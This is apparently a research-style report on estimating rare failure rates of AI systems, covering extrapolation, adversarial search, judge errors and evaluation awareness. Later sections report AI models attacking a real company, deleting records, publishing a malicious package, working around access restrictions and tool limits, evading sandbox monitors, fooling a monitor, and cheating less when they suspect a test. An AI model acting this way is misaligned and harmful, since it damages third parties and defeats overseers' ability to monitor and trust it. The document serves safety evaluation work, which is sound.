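The experiment produced 7,725 rewordings. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of them to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

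1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If ten of about 2,300 evaluation queries have a risk above 10%, F is 0.9957, and 100 new queries have a 35% chance of including at least one with a risk that high. The forecasts came close to the results on the deployment set at several thresholds.

This formula does not extrapolate beyond the highest risk observed in the evaluation set. If no evaluation query has a risk above 50%, F(0.5) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. The random split also made the test fairly easy. Each request had 25 rewordings, so for almost every deployment query, the evaluation set contained several rewordings of the same request. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but it is weak evidence about requests on new subjects.

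### Blending a model with a less safe variant

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, keeps the prompt fixed and extends a trend across models. It needs a less safe variant that fails often on the prompt. Before picking each token, a language model gives every possible token a score called a logit. The tester blends the scores of the two models:

blended logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × variant logit

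At α = 0 the blend is the variant, and at α = 1 it is the original model. The tester samples complete responses (rollouts) from several blends, measures how often each blend fails, and plots the logarithm of the failure rate against α. In the published examples, the points lie close to a straight line wherever the failure rate is below about 50%, so the tester extends the line to α = 1.

Suppose that the office assistant deletes live data in 10% of rollouts at α = 0.6 and in 1% at α = 0.7. If each further step of 0.1 also divides the rate by ten, the original model's rate is 10⁻⁵. The tester never has to observe a failure that rare. But if the true rate at α = 0.7 were 3%, the same extrapolation would give 8 × 10⁻⁴, about 80 times as much. With 100 rollouts per blend, a tester could easily confuse 1% with 3%.

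Blending logits multiplies powers of the two models' token probabilities and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Without the rescaling, the log-probability of any one response would be exactly linear in α. Rescaling and summing the probabilities of many different harmful responses both introduce curvature, so the straight line observed in the cases tested so far may not hold in others.

Logit path extrapolation's developers tested it on Qwen3-4B and a copy altered so that it seldom refuses. They took harmful requests from HarmBench that the original model had refused all 100 times, and tried to identify which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method separated those requests from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

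They scored the separation with the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen request from the first group above one from the second. The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be unchanged if every estimate were a thousand times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier requests, not to measuring their risk, and is not comparable with the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report for matching the probabilities themselves. The new method also beat a simple form of importance sampling, which drew every response from the altered copy and lacked the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

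### Average rates, checked after release

An average failure rate is easier to forecast than the worst query, and OpenAI has compared such forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They used the share of bad responses as their forecast. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use.

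The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a kind of cheating forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses that actually occurred at a rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as how software tools respond. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as simulation, but simulation was better for most of the rates that changed by at least half.

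The simulation could detect new kinds of misbehaviour if they occurred in at least about 0.003% of responses, or one in 33,000. A failure that occurs once in a million responses would be well below that limit.

### How a new kind of failure breaks each forecast

| Forecast | Starts from | Extends to | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail method | The ten riskiest test queries | Riskier queries outside the test | The tail stays straight, and the test includes the riskiest kind of query |
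| Angell and colleagues' forecast | All test queries | New queries of the same kinds | The test already includes risks as high as those of interest |
| Logit path extrapolation | Blends that fail often | The original model on the same prompt | The log failure rate stays straight up to α = 1 |
| Deployment simulation | Conversations with an earlier model | Average rates for the new model | Users and software tools behave as before |

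Suppose that in one request in 10,000 the test and live databases share a name, and that the office assistant then always deletes the live one. If a kind of query makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance that a test of m queries misses it and a deployment of n queries contains it is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

For a test of 1,000 requests and a deployment of a million, this probability is about 90%. The ten highest scores would then come from ordinary requests and could fit a straight line perfectly. In the worked example, that line puts only one query in 2.4 billion above a risk of 50%. The true figure would be one in 10,000, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of about 240,000. The formula 1 − F(τ)ⁿ would give zero. Logit path extrapolation would not help unless the tester had already thought of a prompt with the shared name.

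Now suppose the new failure is a rare response to an ordinary request. In the earlier example, an assistant ran a delete command on the wrong database once in a million attempts and overwrote the live data with an old backup once in 100,000. If the less safe variant makes only the delete command more common, the blends will show a clean trend in delete commands that ends near 10⁻⁶. The true risk of either failure is eleven times that. The Gumbel-tail method would also miss the backup failure if its proxy were the probability of one exact delete command, but it could include that failure if a judge scored repeated responses.

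Importance sampling also has trouble with this variant, but its estimate converges on the true risk given enough responses. Logit path extrapolation has no such guarantee, since more rollouts from the same blends would only narrow its forecast around 10⁻⁶. A tester could check the forecast by drawing ordinary responses from the original model. Drawing 100,000 of them would give about a 63% chance of seeing the backup failure at least once.

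## What does adversarial search show that sampling does not?

Adversarial search can expose a failure that ordinary sampling would almost never reach. An office assistant might delete live data whenever the test and live databases share a name. If this happens in one request in a million, a tester needs about three million ordinary requests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A tester who tries confusing database names might find it in an afternoon, but would still not know how many customers have databases that share a name.

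### What a success and a failure each prove

One verified example of failure proves that the model can fail, however the tester found it. A failure is verified when someone has checked the judge's verdict, for instance by confirming that the live data is gone.

The example shows that the failure rate is above zero, but not how high it is. The tester can repeat the prompt, and 40 deletions in 100 new responses would put the prompt's query risk at about 40%. If such prompts make up a share f of all requests, the failure rate is at least 0.4 × f, but the tester does not know f.

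The responses have to be new because a search favors prompts that happened to fail often. Suppose it tries 1,000 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a query risk of 1%. The prompt with the most failures will usually have failed twice, giving it an apparent query risk of 20%.

An adversarial search that finds no failures does not put an upper limit on the failure rate. A tester who samples 3,000 ordinary requests and sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The tester can't conclude this from 3,000 failed attacks, because the attackers may have tried only misleading instructions and never thought about database names.

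The exception is a search whose attempts are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If such a search finds no failures, the rule of three limits the failure rate under that distribution. A defensive mixture that takes a tenth of its attempts from real use also limits the failure rate in real use, but no more tightly than that tenth would alone. The other nine tenths only improve the chance of finding a failure.

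A failed search can be good evidence that an assistant has no serious flaw if the search would probably have found one. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant has a serious flaw, and the search would find such a flaw 80% of the time. A failed search then lowers the probability of a flaw to 17%. If the search would find the flaw only 10% of the time, the probability falls to 47%. These detection rates are guesses unless the tester has tried the search on models with known flaws.

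### Learning where to look from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind showed how one search could both find failures and measure their rate. They tested two kinds of simulated agents, one that drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall, and one that controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The tester could choose the shape of the track or the body's initial pose, but not the random events that followed.

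A typical trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs. Training took about 300,000 runs, and a random test of that length would still have had about a 7% chance of producing no falls. There were far too few falls to learn which poses were dangerous.

Uesato and colleagues got around this by using earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. They had already recorded each run's start and result during training. From these records they trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure, given the start and the version of the agent. The search then had four steps:

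1. Draw a batch of possible starts from the normal distribution.
2. Use the network to pick the start with the highest predicted probability of failure.
3. Run the final agent from that start.
4. Repeat with a new batch until the agent fails.

Predictions take very little compute compared with runs. The table gives the expected number of runs needed to find one failure, as the median for five agents with the range in brackets.

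| Task | Ordinary sampling | Search with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198-fold (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100-fold (2,100–3,800) |

The savings in time were smaller because the predictor needed training. For the humanoid, ordinary sampling took 77 hours. The search took six minutes after 70 minutes of training, so it was about 61 times faster overall. For driving, it was 27 times faster.

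Another method is to replay the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure for the humanoid, but one of the five agents succeeded from all of its old failure conditions and still failed from others. A developer who retests a model only on its known failures could likewise miss those that remain.

The predictor also served as a guide for importance sampling. If p(x) is the normal probability of start x and f(x) is its predicted probability of failure, the best distribution to draw from is

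q(x) ∝ p(x) × √f(x)

The square root appears because even a dangerous start does not fail every time. Relative to their normal frequencies, a start that is 100 times as dangerous as another is drawn ten times as often. Reweighting then corrects for the uneven sampling, and the estimate is unbiased as long as the predictor never assigns zero to a start that can fail.

This method needed 750 driving runs to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for ordinary sampling. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than the reductions for finding a single failure. A search can succeed by finding one kind of dangerous start, but a good estimate has to cover every kind that contributes much to the rate.

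Uesato and colleagues could check the estimates because simulation took little enough compute to allow 5 million ordinary driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. In case the predictor is poor, they suggest also running ordinary sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the compute needed.

The predictor only has to get the relative danger of different starts right. Multiplying every prediction by ten would not change which starts the search picks or how the estimate weights them, which is why records from weaker agents can be so useful. However, the method depends on the final agent failing in ways similar to the weaker ones. If an office assistant gains a new tool for restoring backups, records from its earlier versions could not show the mistakes it makes with that tool.

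The same predictor also helped to choose between agents that ordinary testing could not separate. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had no failures in an ordinary test, so they tied for first place. The version chosen using the predictor's estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary sampling.

### Contrived failures and missed ones

Language models accept almost any text, so a search can easily leave the range of realistic inputs. Jones and colleagues describe two resulting errors. A false positive is a real failure that is too rare to come up in practice. A false negative is a failure that the search misses because it explored the wrong kind of input or got stuck before reaching the most dangerous ones. For example, a tester who tries a million wordings of a deletion request will not find the shared-name failure if the database names stay the same.

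Uesato and colleagues reduced the first error by choosing only starting conditions that the usual distribution could produce. This method depends on a trustworthy distribution, and it doesn't address failures outside that distribution.

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries instead of individual prompts. They argue that optimizing exact prompts finds strings that real users are unlikely to write, while a category can be general enough to occur in real use and specific enough to cause failures reliably. For the office assistant, a category might be "requests involving two databases with similar names". A developer with usage records could count how often that category occurs, which is hardly possible for one exact prompt.

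Failures found by adversarial search can be realistic. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports an automated search for failures in an in-car assistant that used GPT-5. A BMW expert with seven years' experience of conversational assistants reviewed 20 tests from each group of similar failures and judged all the failure types realistic. These types included ignoring part of a request, changing settings the user had not mentioned, and confirming changes that had not happened. This is one person's judgement of fairly ordinary commands, and a realistic failure can still be rare.

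Counting results within a search does not show how common a failure is. *CART* (2026) describes a search that adapts to each model's responses, and warns that the share of tests used on a category does not estimate its real-world prevalence. The search used most of its tests on two kinds of failure that kept yielding new variants, but the failure rate was highest in a category that received fewer tests.

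Anthropic urges caution about the rough frequencies it reports from a search for interesting failures. The scenarios often contained details tailored to particular models, so a lower rate in another model may only mean that nobody had found a version that triggers the failure in that model. Anthropic also asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in actual use, and whether the model would behave the same way there.

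### Finding faults or imitating real use

Software engineers had a similar argument long before language models. Advocates of the Cleanroom method largely did away with fault-hunting and tested programs on inputs drawn as they would occur in use. The testing expert Boris Beizer argued that this led to false confidence. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) analyzed mathematically which approach would leave a program more reliable after engineers had fixed every failure found. They called fault-hunting "debug testing" and realistic sampling "operational testing".

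In their model, a program has several separate failure regions, each a set of inputs that a single fix would repair. Region i causes failures at rate qᵢ in use, and one debug test hits it with probability dᵢ. After T tests and the resulting fixes, the expected failure rate is

Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ for debug testing, and Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ for operational testing

With only one region, debug testing is better if d is greater than q. If the tests differ in cost and both d and q are small, d and q should each be multiplied by the number of tests the budget allows for that method before they are compared. A search is therefore worthwhile when it raises the chance of a hit by a larger factor than it raises the cost per test.

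When a program has several failure regions, a test method that finds more failures can leave it less reliable than a method that finds fewer. Suppose the office assistant has 100 contrived failures that each occur once in 100 million requests, and one common failure that occurs once in 10,000. Each adversarial search test has a 0.5% chance of hitting any given contrived failure but never hits the common one. After 1,000 search tests, the developer has found and fixed about 99 failures, and the failure rate has fallen by 1%. Testing 1,000 ordinary requests instead would have only about a 10% chance of finding any failure, but fixing what it found would cut the failure rate by 9% on average. Frankl and colleagues call this situation the "debugger's nightmare".

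They also constructed the opposite case, with 20 regions. One region causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 requests, and each of the other 19 causes a failure in 1 of every 10,000. Debug testing is good at finding the large region but poor at finding the others.

| Number of tests | Expected failure rate after debug testing | Expected failure rate after operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
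| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| about 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

At 400 tests, debug testing is slightly less likely than operational testing to have found any failure (64% versus 69%), but it leaves the program more reliable. With more tests, operational testing overtakes it in reliability by finding the smaller failure regions. Frankl and colleagues had to adjust the numbers carefully to get this result, and they considered debug testing's advantage marginal. The opposite mistake, choosing debug testing because it finds more failures when operational testing would leave the program more reliable, arises more naturally.

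Their measure counts all failures as equally harmful, a major difference from testing for catastrophes. If one of the 100 contrived failures erases a company's records and the common one misplaces a heading, the search may have done far more good than sampling. Frankl and colleagues suggest analyzing failures of each severity separately.

The formulas also assume that testers notice every failure and that each fix repairs the whole region without causing new failures. A language model trained to refuse one dangerous prompt may still comply with many rewordings of it, so the formulas probably overstate the benefit of finding each failure.

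For extremely reliable programs, they conclude that debug testing offers the only hope of further improvement, because realistic testing will almost never produce a failure to fix. But even if debug testing improves the program, it cannot show how reliable the program has become.

### Why an adaptive search misjudges what remains

Security engineers face this problem when they decide how long to keep fuzzing a program, which means running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. A blackbox fuzzer keeps altering the same starting files, while a greybox fuzzer also saves and alters any input that reaches new parts of the program. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that a greybox fuzzer therefore becomes more likely to find a given bug as it runs, whereas the usual statistical estimators assume that the distribution of inputs stays the same.

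Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk in a greybox campaign. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop testing when orders of magnitude more is needed to reach the acceptable level of risk. *STADS* (2018) had reported that such estimators performed well even for an adaptive fuzzer, but described that study as preliminary.

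The same thing can happen with a search on a language model. Suppose the first 9,000 attempts to make the office assistant delete live data each have a one-in-a-million chance of success. The search then gets an odd reply about database names and builds on it, which raises the chance to one in 1,000. After ten more failed attempts, the rule of three would put the chance of success per attempt below 3/9,010, or 0.033%, but the true chance is now three times that limit.

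Böhme and colleagues recommend estimating the discovery probability instead, the chance that the next input reveals any new program behaviour. They argue that it is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new bug. New behaviours are common enough to count, and Liyanage found that the discovery probability falls in a nearly straight line as the number of inputs grows, when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Lines fitted to the first 10,000 of a billion inputs explained more than 97% of the variation for most programs. Fuzzers can recognize new behaviour by checking which code has run, but a language model's responses have no equally clear list of behaviours to check against.

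Even a perfect correction would give only the remaining risk, which here means the chance that the fuzzer's next input exposes a bug, rather than the failure rate in customer use. The share of search inputs that cause failures usually overstates the failure rate in use, while a long run without failures can make further searching seem less likely to find one than it is.

A tester can avoid adaptive bias by finishing the learning before measuring. Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on old records, then kept it fixed while they drew new starting conditions. A tester could also use an adaptive search to design a proposal, then freeze it and draw fresh responses, as Yang and colleagues did.

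### Searching for the likeliest failures

A search can avoid some contrived failures by rewarding likelihood as well as harm. Aviation researchers developed adaptive stress testing for this purpose. Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find the likeliest near mid-air collisions for a prototype collision avoidance system. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

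maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being a failure

Each s is a state of the simulation, and each a is an action by the environment, such as another aircraft's turn. A reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error, chooses the actions. Its reward depends on how likely the actions are and whether the run ends in a failure, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes. The program can do this without access to the tested system's internals.

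Suppose one route to a deleted database requires two independent accidents with probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, and another requires four with probabilities of 1% each. The first route has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the second 10⁻⁸, so the search should rank the first higher. The total risk can be much larger than the probability of the most likely route. If a million different routes each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, their total would be 10⁻³. The probabilities also come from the simulator, so they are only as realistic as its model of the environment.

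Lee and Mengshoel extended the method to look for failures that occur in one system but not another. A developer could use this to check whether an update has introduced a new failure.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, applies a related idea to language models. It trains "investigator" models to write prompts that bring out a described behaviour. When that behaviour is very rare, nearly every attempt earns no reward, and the investigator has nothing to learn from. Transluce therefore draws responses from a proposal model that shows the behaviour more readily. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes a reward made up of a score for the behaviour and a correction for how likely the response is under the original model. For a fixed prompt and a response x from the proposal, this is

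S(x) + log p(x) − log q(x)

where S is the score and p and q are the response's probabilities under the original model and the proposal. The reward can improve as the harmful response becomes likelier, even while it remains too rare to appear in ordinary samples.

If S is the logarithm of a score s between 0 and 1, averaging the reward over the proposal's responses gives a lower bound:

log Σ p(x)s(x) ≥ Σ q(x)[log s(x) + log p(x) − log q(x)]

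This result, which Transluce calls the propensity bound, follows from Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. When s is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, the sum on the left is the query risk. In practice, though, the score must be positive for every response the proposal can give.

The earlier two-mode assistant issues a wrong delete command with probability 10⁻⁶ and overwrites live data with probability 10⁻⁵, so its true risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The bound is 10⁻⁶ if the proposal produces only the delete command, and 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ if it produces each mistake half the time. Both values are below the true risk, so a proposal that misses one kind of failure gives a looser bound but still a valid one. A high bound is therefore a good reason to worry, but the risk can also be high when the bound is low. In practice, testers estimate the average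 from a finite sample, so the bound they report has sampling error.

According to Transluce's summary on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, investigators trained with this bound tested models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found cases of models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a larger project, catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour found by automated techniques. It notes that such behaviours have become harder to find as models improve and often appear only after widespread use.

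The propensity bound accounts for how rare the response is, but not how rare the prompt is. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann acknowledges that Transluce's methods find situations that might bring out a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. Schwettmann suggests measuring behaviour on real user data where available, and Transluce is also building simulated users.

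Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, bring the prompt's likelihood into the search. They train investigators to imitate the distribution of prompts given that a behaviour has occurred. By Bayes' rule,

P(prompt | behaviour) ∝ P(prompt) × P(behaviour | prompt)

The investigator is ten times as likely to produce a prompt that is 100 times as common but a tenth as dangerous. If P(prompt) matched real use, the investigator would favour the prompts that contribute most to the failure rate. If P(prompt) came from other text, the investigator would favour prompts that are common in that text.

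### When search should lead

Adversarial search should take priority over sampling when someone is trying to make the model fail. Suppose a prompt makes up one in a billion ordinary requests and has a 1% chance of causing a failure each time it is sent. It adds only 10⁻¹¹ to the failure rate, but an attacker who discovers it needs about 100 attempts on average to cause a failure. Attackers choose inputs after seeing how the model responds, so past usage is a poor guide to future attacks. The tester therefore needs to look for the most dangerous inputs an attacker could find.

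Forecasting can help plan that search. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who could generate attacks with either a cheap model or a more capable, expensive one. They used small samples from both to forecast which model would find the more dangerous query. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

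Search should also take priority over sampling when a single failure would be unacceptable. One verified deletion is enough reason to take away the assistant's permission to delete live data, however rare such deletions are, because missing a real failure would be much worse than fixing a contrived one. A search that finds no deletion does not justify restoring the permission, because it may have missed one.

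The third case is a new product whose inputs nobody can yet predict. Ordinary sampling would require the developer to invent an input distribution, and the resulting bound would apply only to that distribution. A search can at least show which circumstances are dangerous. If it finds the shared-name failure, the developer can ask the first customers how they name their databases and begin to measure how often that circumstance arises, which the search could not show.

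## What can make an estimated failure rate wrong?

Sampling, forecasting and adversarial search all depend on a judge to recognize failures, and even a very accurate judge can make an estimate badly wrong when failures are rare. Suppose an office assistant deletes live data once in a million responses, and the judge wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand. A million responses then produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real deletion, so a tester who counts flags will report a failure rate about a thousand times too high.

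### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let p be the true failure rate. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe responses that it flags. The share of all responses that it flags is then

r = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the standard correction:

p̂ = (r − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works well for common failures, but it is unreliable when failures are rare because it then subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the table, the judge catches 90% of failures, and the tester believes the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.1%. The last column shows how the estimate is affected if that rate is really 0.105%.

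| True failure rate | Share of flags that are real, if f = 0.1% | Corrected estimate, if f is really 0.105% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 90% | 0.6% too high |
| 10⁻³ | 47% | 5.6% too high |
| 10⁻⁴ | 8% | 56% too high |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 6.6 times the true rate |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.09% | 57 times the true rate |

If the false-alarm rate is really 0.095%, the corrected estimate in the bottom row is negative.

Even if s and f are known exactly, the corrected estimate can be far off, because the number of false alarms varies by chance. The standard error of the corrected estimate is √(r(1 − r)/n) / (s − f). For a million responses and a true rate of 10⁻⁶, the standard error is about 35 times the true rate. Reducing it to 10% of the true rate would take about 124 billion responses, compared with 100 million with a perfect judge.

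False alarms can also inflate an importance-sampling estimate, even when the proposal covers every kind of failure. In the earlier example, the proposal raised the chance of a deletion from 10⁻⁵ to one half, which gave each safe response a weight of about 2. One false alarm among 1,000 responses would add 0.002 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true risk. If 0.1% of safe responses were wrongly flagged, about 39% of such tests would contain at least one false alarm.

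### Reviewing the flags, and missing the rest

The better remedy is to check every flagged response and count only the confirmed failures. For a million responses, this means about 1,000 reviews, which a small team could do. In importance sampling, reviewers should start with the flagged responses that have the largest weights, since one mistake there can affect the estimate more than all the other responses combined.

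The review has to be far more accurate than the judge. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they will report ten deletions that never happened alongside the real one. Counting the rows left in the database is therefore a good check, unlike asking a similar language model for a second opinion.

In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. According to Anthropic, the search found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe. Those incidents involved seven test runs, so roughly one flagged transcript in a million recorded an attack.

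Reviewing flags cannot find failures that the judge never flagged. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which included one of the four incidents. If a judge catches a share s of the failures, perfect review of its flags gives an estimate of sp instead of the true rate p. Dividing by s would correct the estimate, but measuring s requires a collection of known failures.

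The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced this problem with a monitor that looks for cheating by AI agents. Its testers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by using cheating examples that people had found by hand. They sensibly treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The true miss rate may also be higher than their estimate, because people tend to find the obvious cases.

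Checking a random sample of unflagged responses helps little when failures are very rare. If all 3,000 responses in a sample are safe, then by the rule of three, the rate of missed failures among unflagged responses could still be as high as 0.1%, a thousand times the rate in the example.

A second judge that works differently can help estimate how many failures the first one missed. Suppose judge A finds 20 real failures, judge B finds 15, and ten are on both lists. A caught ten of B's 15, so its sensitivity is about two thirds and the total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25 failures, so both judges missed about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking animals and seeing how many they catch again. The calculation assumes that the judges' misses are independent. If neither judge recognizes an overwritten backup as lost data, the estimate will leave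 out those failures and be too low, even if the lists overlap well.

A judge that can detect the most serious failures may not exist yet. The Alignment Research Center bases its work on a "catastrophe detector" that would have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never trigger, but it says it does not yet know how to build one.

A judge's sensitivity can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning on its own incidents. The monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the systems under attack were simulated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*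 (2026), gives figures for a monitor that sees only a model's actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox (an isolated test environment), a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs.

Those percentages reflect both skill at escaping and the monitor's misses, so they don't measure sensitivity. But if an update cut a judge's sensitivity from 90% to 45%, the number of confirmed failures would halve without the model becoming any safer. A developer should therefore measure sensitivity again before treating a lower count as progress.

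### When the inputs change

Even with a perfect judge, a failure rate applies only to the input distribution behind it. With f(s) and q(s) again standing for a situation's frequency and query risk, and g(s) for its frequency in later use,

rate in the test = Σ f(s)q(s), and rate in use = Σ g(s)q(s)

The shared-name failure occurs in one request in a million. If a popular setup tool starts giving both databases the same name by default, and such requests grow to 2% of the total, the failure rate rises to 2%, a 20,000-fold increase, even though the model hasn't changed.

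A tester can limit this error by limiting how much the inputs can change. If no situation becomes more than R times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most R times the rate in the test. For example, if R is 10 and the test puts the rate below 10⁻⁶, the rate in use is below 10⁻⁵. No such R exists for situations that the test left out. If such situations make up 1% of real requests, the failure rate could be anything up to about 1%, however many responses the tester collected.

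Anthropic's four incidents, for example, each arose from a test in which Claude had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it had the same name as the fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it.

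Anthropic says its pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended scope. When Anthropic built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The failure was common in this rare situation, and sampling more responses to the old tests would not have revealed it.

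Milder cases came to light as models worked with real websites. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
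- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-browsing tool

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the known cases to be minimal. Access tokens, fees and live forms are common on the web, but a closed test includes them only if someone thinks to add them. A developer could therefore estimate a rate of zero for such actions in a closed test, and be correct about that test, even if the model takes them on the real web.

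### Models that recognize tests

Test inputs differ from those in ordinary use because they are part of a test, and a model may detect this. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI found in a pre-release test that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

This finding greatly weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. Suppose a model gets through 10,000 test runs without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate in runs like these is below 0.03%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only the other 400 runs are evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't, and the limit for those is 0.75%. The true number may be lower than 400, since a model can recognize a test without saying so.

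The model's suspicion did not necessarily make it behave better. It may have considered the possibility that it was in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe this may still act as it would anywhere else. A tester also can't correct the measured rate using the 96% alone, because the correction depends on how much suspicion changes behaviour.

Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested by running the same task with and without telling it so. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one deliberately tempting task, and peralice calls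 the work very tentative. The 34% may also understate the rate in real use, because the model could have suspected a test without being told.

If suspicion of being tested cuts a model's failure rate from 34% to 7%, and the model is suspicious in 96% of test runs but never in real use, its failure rate in use is about four times the measured rate. If suspicion prevents failures completely, the rate in use is 25 times the measured rate. If the model also recognizes the other 4% of tests without mentioning it, the measured rate is zero whatever the true rate is.

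Evaluators have little evidence about which case applies. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity, and in 43% of transcripts a judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the published results give little idea of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, treat a model's ability to tell tests from real use separately from its tendency to do so. This distinction is useful because a model that seldom mentions tests may still be able to recognize them.

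Suspicion that a scenario isn't real can raise the estimated failure rate as well as lower it. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary might do things it would refuse to do to real people. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

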